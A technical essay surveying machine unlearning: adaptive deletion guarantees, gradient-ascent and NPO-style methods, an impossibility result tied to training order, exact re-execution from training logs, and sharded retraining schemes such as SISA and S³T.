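| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | −2 | −2 |

The two databases differ in one record, and in both cases the company deletes it. An observer who sees only the last column can still work out what that record was, if they know that the database was one of these two and how people react. A final sum of 2 means that the deleted record was −1, and a final sum of −2 means that it was 1. The observer can infer this because the deleted record affected who stayed, not because the company calculated the sum incorrectly.

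Chourasia and Shah describe a more realistic version. A published model reveals that a particular person was in the training data, and many members of that person's group then withdraw. The group is thinly represented in the next model, which can reveal that the person belonged to it. They also construct an attack on a published median. The attacker keeps replacing other records with copies of the first median, so the median usually stays at that value even after the person whose record originally held it deletes the record. If the deletion is the tenth edit, the next release reveals the deleted value with at least 99% probability.

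As Chourasia and Shah acknowledge, the example doesn't contradict Ginart and colleagues' definition, which applies only when people choose their deletion requests independently of the model. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) likewise covers only sequences of requests that don't depend on earlier models. This is a serious restriction, because seeing what a model reveals about them is a natural reason for people to withdraw their data.

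The example also shows that the counterfactual run is ambiguous. If the differing record had never existed, the first sum would have been 0, the person with the 2 would have left, and the final sum would have been −2 in both rows. Retraining on the retained data keeps other people's departures fixed, even if the deleted record influenced them. Removing that influence would also require recreating the decisions people would have made without the record, which no training log contains.

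### The remedy and its price

Chourasia and Shah propose that the system keep no secret state, so each update starts from the last published model. They also want training to be differentially private for the people who remain, meaning that replacing any one record would change the probabilities of the published models only slightly. If a model barely reflects any individual record, other people's reactions to it can't encode much about that record.

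The protection still weakens as people see more models. Suppose the deletion guarantee allows a difference of ε_dd when requests don't depend on the published models, and the privacy guarantee allows ε_dp for each model. If requests depend on p published models, the total allowed difference is ε_dd + p × ε_dp. With ε_dd = 0.1 and ε_dp = 0.5, ten models bring the total to 5.1. These values are Rényi divergences, a related measure that can be converted into an ε and a δ. Chourasia and Shah also prove that the deletion guarantee requires some privacy for the retained records. If an observer can tell from the models whether a particular record is present, suitably chosen requests can preserve that information after the record is deleted.

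The guarantee requires noise in every model, including those trained before anyone asks for a deletion. For strongly convex losses, the extra loss from this noise grows with the number of weights and shrinks with the square of the number of records. No differentially private method can do better in general, so deletion adds no further loss of accuracy.

Guarantees are much harder to obtain for neural networks. Chourasia and Shah's theorem for non-convex losses assumes that the loss is bounded and requires a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of weights. The number of training steps therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights, and each step uses the whole dataset. A network with a billion weights would need billions of passes over its data.

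The ban on secret state also affects the choice of optimiser, because a system couldn't privately carry over accumulated momentum or Adam's averages between requests. It would have to publish and certify them with the weights, or reset them to zero.

### Which model is the reference?

Chourasia and Shah allow the result to be compared with any reference that never depended on the deleted record or on requests that record influenced, so it need not resemble a retrained model. They point out that a company could answer every deletion request by publishing the same untrained model. This would plainly remove the record but fail a test of similarity to retraining.

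The guarantee in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) covers everything the system stores, but the comparison is with a model trained on a smaller dataset. Suppose a company trains on a random sample of 1,000 records and discards the others. Ten people in the sample withdraw, and the company retrains on the other 990. Retraining from scratch would have drawn a fresh sample of 1,000, so the result fails the older definition, though neither the model nor the stored records reveal anything about the ten. The result meets the new definition, which treats the sample as the original dataset. This helps with learners that depend on few examples, but ordinary neural-network training uses all of them.

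Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, compare two unlearned models. One is trained on all the data before the unlearning algorithm deletes the example, and the other is trained on the retained data alone before the algorithm runs with an empty request. They use this comparison because, if the reference were an ordinary retrained model, ordinary training would have to include noise, and every model would lose some accuracy even if nobody ever asked for a deletion. When the unlearning algorithm runs on both models, it can add the noise itself, and the company can train however it likes until the first request. Koloskova and colleagues adopt this form and place no restriction on the original training algorithm, which may be momentum or Adam.

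But this weaker definition doesn't guarantee that the unlearned model resembles one from ordinary retraining, or that it works. An unlearning algorithm that overwrites every model with random weights satisfies it with ε and δ both zero. Mu and Klabjan note a similar loophole in the older definition, but there the original training algorithm would also have to produce random weights. Under the weaker one, a company could train an excellent model and replace it with random weights at the first deletion request.

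Something close to this happens in practice. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied Koloskova and colleagues' method to a small image classifier. The classifier's accuracy on a ten-class task, where guessing gives 10%, fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of ordinary training didn't restore it. Accuracy therefore needs a separate guarantee. Sekhari and colleagues provide one by counting how many examples their algorithm can delete while its expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible.

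Making a certificate too general can rule out a method that is both fast and accurate. Dolgova and Stich consider a certificate that holds whatever weights the unlearning algorithm starts from. If the algorithm could turn a trained model into an accurate unlearned one in far fewer steps than retraining needs, the certificate would make that result hard to tell apart from the result of starting at random weights. The random start would then usually lead to an accurate model too, so the algorithm would be a faster way to retrain. They avoid this problem by certifying only starting points that are close to the retrained model, which requires a bound on that distance.

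Gunn proves a similar result about methods certified for every possible training algorithm. A training algorithm could behave normally unless the data contain one special record, in which case it returns a blank model. Deleting the special record along with the example must give nearly the same result as deleting the example from a normally trained model, because the retained data are the same. But in the first case the unlearning algorithm received only a blank model. The trained model therefore gives it no real advantage, and it can do no better than retraining. An unlearning method can improve on retraining only if its certificate relies on facts about the training algorithm.

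## Can a method that sees only the final weights match retraining?

Most unlearning methods for language models don't take into account how the model was trained. They start from the finished weights, compute gradients on the deleted examples, and use those gradients to update the weights. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) call this local unlearning in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. It takes little compute, because the amount needed doesn't grow with the retained data, and it requires no training logs or old checkpoints. But Yu and colleagues argue that it can't reliably match retraining when a model was trained on different datasets in stages.

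### Three local methods

The oldest of the three methods is gradient ascent. Training steps against an example's gradient to lower the loss, and ascent steps along it to raise the loss:

w ← w + ηg

Ascent computes the deleted example's gradient, g, at the final weights, while training computed it at the weights the model had at the time, so ascent does not exactly reverse training. If the finished model fits the example almost perfectly, g is close to zero, however much the example changed the course of training.

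Ascent also has no natural stopping point. A language model's loss on an example is −log π, where π is the probability it gives to the recorded answer, so the loss grows without limit as π approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tried ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When they deleted 5% of the authors, the model briefly became more like a retrained one, then lost its general abilities and produced gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse. It happens because the gradient stays roughly the same size after the model has stopped predicting the deleted answer, so each step does as much damage as the last.

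Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), minimises a different loss:

(2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

Here π₀ is the answer's probability before unlearning began, and β is a setting unrelated to momentum's β. The loss can't fall below zero. Each example's gradient points the same way as in gradient ascent, but NPO multiplies it by 2π^β/(π^β + π₀^β). With β = 1, this factor starts at 1, drops to two thirds when the probability has halved, and is about 0.02 when the probability is a hundredth of π₀. Examples that the model has already forgotten therefore have little further effect on the weights.

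Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, point out that the factor is close to 1 for every example at the start, so NPO begins much like gradient ascent. Their version, SimNPO, drops π₀ and uses the answer's average probability per token (a word or part of a word):

(2/β) log(1 + π^(β/n))

where n is the number of tokens. This puts more pressure on short answers, which NPO had trouble unlearning. All three methods are still standard baselines. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), for instance, tests them on the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5.

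### Why the order of training matters

Yu and colleagues prove their result for linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Training has two stages, one on dataset A and one on dataset B. Each stage minimises

‖Xw − y‖² + μ‖w − w_prev‖²

where X holds the stage's inputs, y the correct outputs and w_prev the weights from the previous stage. The first term fits the current data and the second keeps the weights near their previous values. Since the second stage starts from the result of the first, A then B gives different weights from B then A, except in special cases that have probability zero if the data come from continuous distributions.

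Now apply gradient ascent to both models, using the same k deleted examples and the same learning rate. One step on the average squared error is

w ← w + (2η/k) X_Uᵀ(X_U w − y_U)

where X_U and y_U are the inputs and outputs of the deleted examples. To follow the gap between the two models, Δw, subtract one model's update from the other's. The outputs y_U cancel, and after t steps

Δw_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δw₀, with M = (2η/k) X_UᵀX_U

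I is the identity matrix, which leaves the gap unchanged. M adds to the gap in every direction that the deleted inputs span and has no effect in other directions. Ordinary training on the same squared error would use I − M, which shrinks the gap if the steps are small. Ascent changes the minus sign to a plus, so the gap grows.

The models' predictions also diverge. Yu and colleagues prove that, after some initial number of steps, the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions on test data is at least a constant times (1 + ρ)²ᵗ, where ρ is a positive growth rate. For example, a gap of 0.01 that grows by 10% a step passes 1 after 49 steps. Two models that far apart can't both be close to the same retrained model.

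A model with one weight shows the problem. Let A be an example with input 1 and output 1, and B an example with input 1 and output 0. With μ = 1 and a starting weight of 0, each stage sets the weight halfway between its previous value and the current example's output. Training on A and then B gives a weight of 0.25, while training on B and then A gives 0.5. Deleting A should give a weight of 0 in both cases, because only B is left. With η = 0.05, each ascent step increases the weight's distance from 1 by 10%.

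| Ascent steps | Weight if A came first | Weight if A came last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 7 | −0.46 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 20 | −4.05 | −2.36 | 1.68 |

Each model passes very close to the correct weight, one after three steps and the other after seven, and then moves past it. To stop at the right step, an engineer would need to know the retrained model's loss on A, which depends on B. In a model with many weights, even stopping at the right step might not be enough, because ascent never corrects differences in directions that the deleted inputs don't span.

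### Experiments on language models

Yu and colleagues then looked for the same effect in five language models: Llama models with 1, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion. They trained each one in four stages, on general instructions, the TOFU authors, school mathematics from a dataset called GSM8K, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages kept the same order. Then they tried to unlearn the refusals with each of the three local methods. (They did this to study training order, and kept the resulting models private.)

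The forget score is the fall in the average log probability of the standard refusal and 20 paraphrases of it. The scores here were measured after one pass of gradient ascent over the refusal data. Unlearning also changed accuracy on GSM8K, and the last column gives the difference in that change between the best and worst orders.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last | Spread in GSM8K change (percentage points) |
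|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.893 | 5.341 | 6.346 | 0.178 | 47 |
| Llama 8B | 14.851 | 7.203 | 8.217 | 2.920 | 12 |
| Llama 13B | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.621 | 0.146 | 24 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.330 | 10.082 | 8.143 | 0.547 | 57 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 1.368 | 2.704 | −0.855 | 28 |

For Llama 1B, a score of 7.893 means the refusals became roughly 2,700 times less likely, while 0.178 means they became only 16% less likely. Qwen 14B's negative score means trying to unlearn the refusals made them more likely on average. This can happen if probability moves from the deleted wording to its paraphrases.

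Models that learned the refusals last were usually the slowest to forget them, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. It held in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The exceptions were the two Qwen models with SimNPO, although the paper's text mentions only the smaller one. The paper also prints the SimNPO loss without the division by answer length, so its SimNPO results may not carry over to the original method.

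The one-weight example has a recency effect too, because the weight fits the most recent data better and has to move further to unlearn it. That can't fully explain the effect in language models. Some of the Llama 1B and 8B models gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning, on both the refusals and the retained questions, and still diverged within a few steps. Yu and colleagues suggest that a falling learning rate leaves a model especially well fitted to its final stage of training. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) found that networks that had memorised more of their training data were easier to make forget. This may also be part of the explanation, but the paper didn't vary the order of training.

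Because these experiments take so much computation, most of the language-model results come from single runs. Yu and colleagues repeated the unlearning of Qwen 1.5B with four random seeds. The results for each order were close together during the first few steps but spread out later. The recency effect held for this model at every learning rate they tried, but for a Llama model only at the larger ones. Slow forgetting didn't always protect other abilities. At a high learning rate, the Qwen 1.5B model that had learned the refusals last forgot them most slowly but also lost the most performance on the retained data.

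The order of training also affected how much the model forgot. Yu and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 40 unsafe prompts, each paired with a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers. They trained the model on the three kinds of answer in each of the six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings. In four of the orders, only that wording became unlikely. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, the other compliant wording also became less likely than the refusal.

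Someone who wants to remove the content as well as the wording could add related facts to the deletion set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* found that this improved forgetting with all five methods tested, even with the number of examples held fixed, but did more damage to the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues restarted the optimiser, AdamW (a variant of Adam), at the beginning of each training stage. This reset its two averages, so the lasting differences between training orders had to be in the weights. The averages become a second source of path dependence if a developer carries them over between stages.

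### How far does the impossibility result go?

The theorem shows that two training histories can't both lead to one target, but retraining doesn't always have one target. If someone deletes a few examples from A, retraining on the rest of A and then B gives a different model from retraining on B and then the rest of A. Each history has its own counterfactual run, so a good unlearning method should produce two different models. Gradient ascent would still fail eventually, because the gap between its results grows without limit while the gap between the two targets is fixed. But engineers stop ascent long before that, and the theorem doesn't show that it must have failed by the time they stop.

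The proof uses training order only to guarantee that there is some initial difference to enlarge. The factor (I + M)ᵗ enlarges any initial difference in the affected directions, including one caused by a different random seed.

The main language-model experiments avoid the problem of separate targets because they delete a whole stage and keep the other three in the same order. All four histories therefore have the same counterfactual run, apart from random numbers. If the unlearned models clearly differ, at most one can match that run. However, Yu and colleagues didn't report results for a retrained model, so these experiments don't show which order came closest, or how close.

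The exponential growth depends on the squared error, whose gradient gets larger as the prediction gets worse. Language models use a logarithmic loss, whose gradient levels off. For logistic regression, which uses the same kind of loss, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows only in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The gap between two histories can level off as well. In a logistic model with one weight and small steps, ascent multiplies a small gap by at most 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model first gave to the deleted label. This limit is 10 if p is 90% and 100 if p is 99%, so the gap can still grow a lot, but not exponentially without end. Yu and colleagues have no theorem for NPO or SimNPO.

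More generally, the final weights may not contain enough information for local unlearning to match retraining. Suppose the "model" is an average, its value is 10, and someone deletes a record of 20. If there were two records, the other was 0, so the new average should be 0. If there were five, the remaining four average 7.5. The correct answer can't be determined from the 10 and the 20 alone.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal prove a version of this in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* for any method that receives only the trained model and the deleted examples. If two datasets produce the same model but retraining after the deletion would produce very different models, no such method can meet a formal unlearning guarantee for both and still be useful. This seems a firmer basis for pessimism than the divergence theorem, because it doesn't depend on gradient ascent or how long it runs.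 It also suggests a remedy, since saving the number of records would be enough in the example of the average.

According to Yu and colleagues, a method can't be local, work without knowledge of the training history, and match retraining in general all at once. Their result doesn't cover methods that use retained data, prepare for deletions during training, store a record of the training run, or come with certificates based on stronger assumptions.

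Retained data helps. When Fan and colleagues deleted 5% of TOFU's fictional authors, plain gradient ascent reduced a measure of the model's general usefulness from 0.62 to zero. With added training on retained data, it fell only to 0.56. SimNPO, also with retained data, scored 0.99 out of 1 on "forget quality", a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models respond alike to the deleted questions. But the two models still differed on the retained questions, where the unlearned model gave correct answers an average probability of only 0.56, against 0.99 for the retrained model.

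### Separate momentum for forgetting and retaining

Many methods that use retained data alternate between forgetting steps, which raise the loss on deleted examples, and retaining steps, which lower it on retained examples. If both share the same momentum, a retaining step also continues part of the last forgetting step. In *DualOptim*, Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) found that an image classifier's forgetting gradients were much larger and more variable than its retaining gradients. They gave each kind of step its own optimiser, with Adam for forgetting and the optimiser from the original training for retaining.

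They tested this by deleting a random 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and comparing the result with a retrained network on four measures: accuracy on deleted, retained and new images, and the success of an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data. Adding DualOptim to an existing method, SFRon, reduced the average gap from 0.51 to 0.44 percentage points. The bigger gain was in reliability, with the average standard deviation across five random choices of deleted images falling from 2.33 to 0.66 points. For another method, SalUn, the average gap fell from 3.47 to 0.93 points, although accuracy on new images got worse.

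Separate optimisers helped language models much less. *DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the forgetting and retaining gradients in these models don't always conflict, so complete separation discards information useful to both kinds of step. The method instead keeps one shared average of all the gradients, plus a separate correction for each kind of step. The corrections shrink to zero when the two sets of gradients agree, and the method then behaves like a single optimiser. If the gradients cancel out, the shared average shrinks and the method behaves like DualOptim.

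The largest improvement came in a test that made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 20 real people. Both methods had forgetting scores of about 98 out of 100, but the score for knowledge about other people fell from 61.5 before unlearning to 48.4 with DualOptim+ and 37.5 with DualOptim. DualOptim+ needs three times as much optimiser memory as Adam, though storing the numbers at lower precision reduces this to three quarters of Adam's usual amount with little loss of performance.

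None of this is a guarantee. The theorem in *DualOptim* compares upper bounds on how much the weights vary from run to run, and it assumes that the forgetting and retaining gradients are almost uncorrelated. It doesn't limit the distance to a retrained model, so a method could produce nearly the same weights on every run and still be far from that model. The forgetting score in *DualOptim+* rewards answers that differ from the original ones, whether or not a retrained model would give them.

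Both methods also start their momentum at zero when unlearning begins. They separate the new forgetting and retaining gradients but don't correct the momentum or averages left over from the original training.

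## Can training be re-run exactly without the example?

The impossibility result of Yu and colleagues doesn't cover developers who kept a record of the training run. They can load a checkpoint from before the model first saw the deleted example and repeat the recorded steps from there without the example. Stewart tried this method, called re-execution, over short windows. With the right records, it can exactly reproduce the training state of a specified counterfactual run, though it often takes nearly as much compute as training again.

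### The log and the checkpoints

Training programs often split a minibatch into smaller microbatches and add up their gradients before updating the weights. For each microbatch, the log has to include its examples in order, its random seed, the learning rate, and whether an update followed. A compact design uses 32 bytes per microbatch, replacing the list of examples with a short code that can be looked up in a separate table. The log of a run with 800,000 microbatches then takes up about 26 megabytes.

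Checkpoints are much bigger, because they must include the optimiser state. If each weight takes two bytes and each of Adam's two averages takes four, a full checkpoint is five times the size of the weights alone. That comes to about 13 gigabytes for a model with 1.3 billion weights and 130 gigabytes for one with 13 billion.

To delete an example, the program works through these steps:

1. Load the last full checkpoint from before the example's first use.
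2. For each later microbatch in the log, restore the recorded seed and learning rate.
3. Rebuild the microbatch in its original order, but put a dummy in the deleted example's slot and multiply the dummy's loss by zero.
4. Add up the gradients and update the weights wherever the original run did. If no retained example contributed to an update, skip it.

The dummy keeps the shape of the computation the same. If the program closed the gap instead, the GPU might add the retained examples' numbers in a different order, which can change the result because computers round after each addition. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit on an ordinary machine. The retained examples might also receive different random numbers, for instance in dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

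The program also has to sum the losses rather than average them over the remaining examples. If one example is removed from a minibatch of four, averaging over the other three raises each one's weight from a quarter to a third. This is a legitimate way to train without the example, but it is a different counterfactual run.

### Why an empty update isn't harmless

If someone deletes every example behind one update, the gradient for that update becomes zero, but taking the step with AdamW still changes the whole training state. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, the step first shrinks every weight slightly (weight decay). It then fades the two running averages, multiplying m by β₁ and v by β₂, and moves the weights according to the faded averages. It also increases the step count, which affects the correction for the averages starting at zero.

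For example, if a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, a zero gradient lowers m from 1 to 0.9 and v from 1 to 0.999. The weight still moves by about 90% of an ordinary step, not counting weight decay.

PyTorch optimisers skip the step when a gradient is missing, but not when it is zero. Multiplying a loss by zero gives a zero gradient, so the re-execution program has to detect empty updates and skip them. A developer could instead define the counterfactual run as one that takes the empty steps. Either choice allows an exact match if both runs follow it.

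### Why a later checkpoint won't do

A checkpoint saved after the example's first use already carries its influence. In a toy test with a tiny version of the language model GPT-2, re-running training from a checkpoint saved after some of the deleted examples had been used gave weights that differed by up to 0.029 from those of a model retrained without the examples. In a separate test, which started from a checkpoint saved before any of them had been used, the weights and optimiser state matched bit for bit. The first test's re-run model had a perplexity on the retained data (a measure of how badly it predicts text) within 0.01% of the retrained model's. Both models had learned very little, so this is weak evidence about larger ones, but it is another case where ordinary scores would not have revealed a mismatch in the weights.

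Some certified methods deliberately rewind to a checkpoint already influenced by the example and add noise to hide the remaining difference from a model trained without it, so the result is not exact.

### A bit-for-bit match on three language models

Larger tests used Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion. In each test, the counterfactual run followed the recorded order, seeds, learning rates and update boundaries, but gave the deleted examples zero weight. The re-run followed the same record using a copy of the dataset without those examples.

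The two runs ended with identical weights and optimiser state in every test. For the smaller Pythia model, this held for four patterns of deletion. For the larger one, it held after a random 5% of the examples were deleted, and all 2,775,208,960 stored numbers in the model matched. The Llama test deleted 400 of the 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in TOFU.

This is strong evidence that the procedure works at the scale of a few billion weights. The text of the deleted examples wasn't in the re-run's dataset, so it couldn't have affected the steps after the checkpoint. But the two runs shared code, and a mistake in that code, such as mishandling an empty update, would affect both and leave them matching. Comparing the result with one from an independently written program would be a harder test.

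All three models were already pretrained when the logging began. The Pythia models then trained further on Wikipedia text, and the Llama model on TOFU. If a deleted example had also appeared in the original pretraining data, re-execution would not remove that earlier influence. For the same reason, it can't remove an example from a finished model whose developer kept no logs or early checkpoints.

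### "Trained without the example" describes several models

These tests use a trace-preserving counterfactual run, in which everything in the record stays the same except that the deleted examples contribute nothing. This is only one of the runs that could have happened without those examples.

Take a model with a single weight w that starts at 0. Four examples have the targets A = 1, B = 5, C = 2 and D = 4, and each has a loss of ½(w − target)², so its gradient is w minus the target. With minibatches of two, summed gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, one pass gives these results:

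| Run | First minibatch | Second minibatch | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A, B | C, D | 1.08 |
| Without B, its slot left empty | A | C, D | 0.68 |
| Without B, gap closed | A, C | D | 0.67 |
| Without B, reshuffled | D, A | C | 0.65 |

The last three models differ, although all were trained on the same retained data and none was influenced by B. In the language-model tests, filtering out the deleted examples first, or repacking the retained ones into full minibatches, also gave different weights from the trace-preserving run.

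If the developer specifies the counterfactual run before any deletion requests arrive, they can't later pick whichever retrained model looks best. But the trace-preserving run is slightly artificial, because someone who had never collected B would have had no reason to train on a half-empty minibatch. The record can also preserve decisions that the deleted example influenced. If the example made the loss jump and an engineer lowered the learning rate in response, the re-run repeats the lower rate.

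The Llama test shows how much the choice of reference matters. Exact re-execution appeared to fail completely on TOFU's forget-quality test, probably because the reference, a published model trained without the deleted authors, had been trained with a different recipe. The p-value, which is near zero when the two models' answers clearly differ, was 6 × 10⁻⁸ before the deletion and 4 × 10⁻⁸ after it. The models also differed on the retained authors, where the published model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.88, compared with 0.16 for the re-executed one.

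The Llama model had learned little about any of the authors. Exact deletion lowered the average probability of the deleted answers only from 0.168 to 0.167, so this experiment can't show how exact deletion affects material a model has memorised well.

### How much training has to be repeated

Re-execution has to begin before the first use of any deleted example. Suppose m deleted examples fall at random positions in a run that passes over the data once. They divide the run into m + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the re-run can skip only the first. The expected share to repeat is therefore

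m/(m + 1)

On average, the program has to repeat 50% of the training steps for one deletion and about 95% for 20. These figures assume that a checkpoint exists just before each example's first use. With sparser checkpoints, the program also has to repeat the steps between the previous checkpoint and the first use.

With more passes, a smaller share of the training can be reused, because every example normally appears in the first pass. Deleting m examples from a run of E passes means repeating, on average, a share 1 − 1/(E(m + 1)) of the run. For one deletion from a three-pass run, that is 83%.

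A random deletion of 5% of Pythia 2.8B's training examples was almost certain to include at least one from the first few updates, so re-execution saved about 1.5% of the original run's time, taking 3,136 seconds instead of 3,183.

Batching deletion requests greatly reduces retraining, since twenty deletions require about 0.95 of a run in one batch but about half a run each, or ten runs in total, when handled one by one. Each re-run must also save new checkpoints, because the old ones from after the restart point still contain the deleted example's influence. The language-model tests handled one request each, so they don't show how well replacing checkpoints works over a long series of requests.

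Developers can also place the data they expect to have to delete near the end of training. If all the deletions fall in the last tenth of a one-pass run, re-execution never has to repeat much more than a tenth of the run. Later examples are therefore easier to remove by re-execution, the reverse of the recency effect that Yu and colleagues found with local methods.

### Does the re-run have to be deterministic?

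All the large tests ran on a single GPU with fixed software. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between CPUs and GPUs, even with the same seeds. A developer who promises a bit-for-bit match would have to keep the original software and the same type of hardware for as long as removal requests might arrive. Large models train on many GPUs at once, and the order in which the GPUs' results are combined can also affect the rounding.

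Engineers have made progress on repeatable training for other reasons, such as diagnosing training runs that went wrong. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for one of the main computations in language models, can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling made the deterministic version of the affected step up to 1.28 times as fast. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is deterministic from end to end.

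Reproducible training can still require much more computation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a reproducible pretraining run on several eight-GPU machines. The run took 27.8 days of computation, about five times as much as optimised PyTorch would have needed. *CertiSum* (2026) addresses the harder problem of making training identical across different platforms and different ways of dividing the work among chips.

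But removing an example doesn't require determinism. Restarting from a clean checkpoint on the retained data removes it even if the GPU rounds differently, as does retraining with a new seed. Determinism lets the developer match one particular counterfactual run, which makes the claim of removal easier to check. If a person only wants her data removed, a clean restart may be enough, and it avoids the slower deterministic software, but the developer still has to repeat nearly all of the training.

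### Confining an example to one shard

Another approach changes the original training so that each example can influence only part of the system. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) called their version SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It divides the data into separate shards and trains one model on each, with no exchange of gradients between models. The models' predictions are then combined by voting or averaging. Deleting an example then requires retraining only the model whose shard held it. With a million examples in ten shards, that retraining uses about a tenth of the data (cleverhans).

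Several deletions soon reach most of the shards. If S is the number of shards and K random requests arrive together, each shard escapes with probability (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. The expected share of the data to retrain on is therefore about

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

The table compares this with re-execution of an ordinary one-pass run.

| Random deletions handled together | Re-execution of one model | Retraining with ten shards |
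|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% |
| 20 | 95% | 88% |
| 30 | 97% | 96% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards. They considered this acceptable because data from Google suggested that people ask to remove only about one item in a million. But the limit depends on the number of requests, regardless of the dataset's size. One in a million from a billion examples is 1,000 requests, enough to affect practically all of 20 shards. Handling them one at a time would mean 1,000 retrainings, each a twentieth of a full run, for a total of 50 full runs.

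SISA also divides each shard into slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving a checkpoint before each new slice. If the deleted example is in slice four, retraining starts from the checkpoint after slice three. This re-runs only part of the shard's training, but it speeds up a single deletion by at most 1.5 times on average, because the skipped early stages use little data and so take little compute.

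### What happens to each shard's optimiser

Each shard's model has its own optimiser, so the deleted example's gradient never enters the momentum or Adam averages of the other models. Sharing one momentum total between the models would break the isolation between shards. Retraining a shard's model from scratch also resets its optimiser.

Slices need more care because Bourtoule and colleagues describe the slice checkpoints as saved parameters, meaning weights. If the original run carried its momentum from one slice into the next, but retraining loads only the weights and sets the momentum to zero, the result isn't the model that the original procedure would have produced without the example. The example is still gone, since neither the old weights nor the zeros contain it. The developer can easily fix the mismatch by saving the optimiser state in every slice checkpoint, or by also resetting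 the optimiser at every slice boundary in the original run.

### The cost in accuracy

SISA's guarantee compares the system with another SISA system trained without the example. It doesn't promise the accuracy of one model trained on all the retained data, and splitting the data can reduce accuracy badly. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each:

| Dataset | Deletions | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
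|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure measures how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Each ImageNet model sees only a few examples per class, and voting recovers only part of the accuracy this loses. In a related test, averaging the models' scores for every label instead of counting votes narrowed the gap by about four points.

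Starting from a pretrained model helps much more. When a network pretrained on ImageNet was adapted to CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using ten shards lowered accuracy by only about four points, or by less than one point when the model was allowed five guesses. But the pretraining data still influences every shard's model, so the guarantee covers only the data used for adaptation.

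Bourtoule and colleagues also tried grouping people who were likely to withdraw, so that their requests would hit fewer shards. This reduced retraining but lowered accuracy on SVHN from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that such grouping could also make predictions less fair, since people whom a model treats badly may be especially likely to withdraw. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same basic trade-off in adapting large models, where using more shards reduces the computation needed to forget an example but increases the computation needed to run the system.

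### Switching off adapters instead of retraining

Retraining even one shard can interrupt a service. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) presents S³T, a system that avoids most retraining. It keeps a pretrained model's weights fixed and adds small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to the model's layers.

Within each shard, the first adapter trains on slice 1. The system then freezes it and trains a second adapter, in another layer, on slices 1 and 2. The third trains on slices 1 to 3, and so on. If someone deletes an example from slice 3, the system switches off the third adapter and all later ones. The remaining adapters never depended on slice 3, and their stored averages don't matter because they won't train again.

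This removes the example exactly, but the result matches a model that stopped training after slice 2, without the retained examples in slice 3 or anything that came later. A deletion from slice 1 would leave no usable adapters, so S³T trains several copies on the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy can still use its adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. After another deletion from slice 2, the third copy can still use its adapters for slices 3 and 4.

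Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measure how many deletion requests a system can handle, on average, before it has to retrain from scratch. With five shards of 32 slices, training eight orders let S³T handle about 1.6 times as many as SISA. They prove that using more orders than slices doesn't improve the growth rate of this number, although it can leave a better model available after each deletion. Over 1,000 deletions from CIFAR-10, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S³T to process the deletions, and full retraining took 25 times as long. But S³T requires the developer to train all the extra copies before anyone asks for a deletion.

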